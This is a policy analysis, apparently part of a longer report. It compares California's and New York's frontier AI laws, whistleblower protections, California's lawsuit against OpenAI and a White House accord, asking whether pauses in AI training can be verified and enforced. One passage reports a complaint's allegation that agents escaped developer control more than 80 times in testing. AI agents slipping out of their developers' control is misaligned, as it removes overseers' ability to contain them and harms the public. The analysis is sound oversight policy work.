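California was the first state to regulate frontier developers, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) explains. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which legislators later amended to resemble California's law more closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
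| Disclosure | A public framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model | A public framework, and a statement filed with the state |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state | The framework must cover it |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Future training dates | No duty to report them | No duty to report them |
| Who can look inside | The attorney general, through an investigation | State authorities, through an investigation |
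| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

Most of these duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In California, a developer can come under the law as soon as it starts such a run, because the law counts the compute the developer intends to use. The developer still doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun.

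A developer could make a promise about dates legally binding in California by including it in the framework it publishes. State law requires the largest developers to comply with their published frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false statements about that compliance. If such a company wrote "we will not begin pretraining before 10 January" into its framework and started in December, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The same sentence in a blog post or a separate company policy would not have that effect.

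Even then, the company could first remove the promise from its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could start the run and announce the change almost a month later. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at a fortieth of the cost of renting 20,000 chips for the six-week delay in the earlier example.

California allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as these concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule would be very useful if it also covered job logs.

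Illinois has a separate measure for frontier AI, SB 315. Audits under any state law would help check training plans only if auditors could read schedules and job logs. An auditor who could read only the published framework could confirm that a company had a procedure for delaying a training run, but not whether it had delayed one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State authorities don't always need an AI-specific law to sue a developer. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, partly under the state's general ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing.

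Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these incidents, and it is unclear how many it disclosed because of the subpoena. Investigators could use the same power to obtain a training schedule or a scheduler log if they suspected that a company had lied about a pause.

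The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. One false announcement might count once, or once for each customer it misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

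A lawsuit starts only after somebody has grounds for suspicion, and it can take years. Governments may also have conflicting interests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but a state that benefits from the industry in this way may hesitate to demand a long pause.

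### Who can report a broken promise

An employee who has seen the scheduler log may be the first person outside management to know that a training run started early. Whether the law protects them if they report it depends on their job and where they work.

California's frontier law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a cluster engineer who books chips. The state's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct. New York's general law is broader and includes former employees and independent contractors. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

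Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, so it may cover some embedded evaluators.

US law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who discovered a hidden training run could use that protection if the run was illegal. But breaking a voluntary promise about dates often isn't illegal, unless the company has also deceived investors or customers. The protection might therefore cover an evaluator who tells the government about a minor breach of California's framework rules, but not one who reports a secret run that broke the company's publicly announced pause.

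Two Senate bills from 2025 would change parts of this. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers as well as legal violations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and details of model architecture on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. That act would override most of the exclusions in METR's agreement with Anthropic, but it mainly concerns testing before deployment, so even that access might come after the start date had passed.

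### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters noted that the one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work. The accord is voluntary and gives inspectors no right of entry, though Trump called it "morally binding".

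The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said that its November agreements with evaluators supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord leaves signatories so much freedom that OpenAI could cite it while limiting whom the assessors spoke to and excluding its future training schedule from their work.

The accord has no penalty for a false declaration, but federal law might provide one if the companies sent their plans to a government agency in writing. Knowingly lying to an agency about something material within its responsibilities is a crime, even when the report is voluntary. The agency would need no new powers to receive a plan that a company chose to send. A company that announces its plan only in a blog post avoids this risk.
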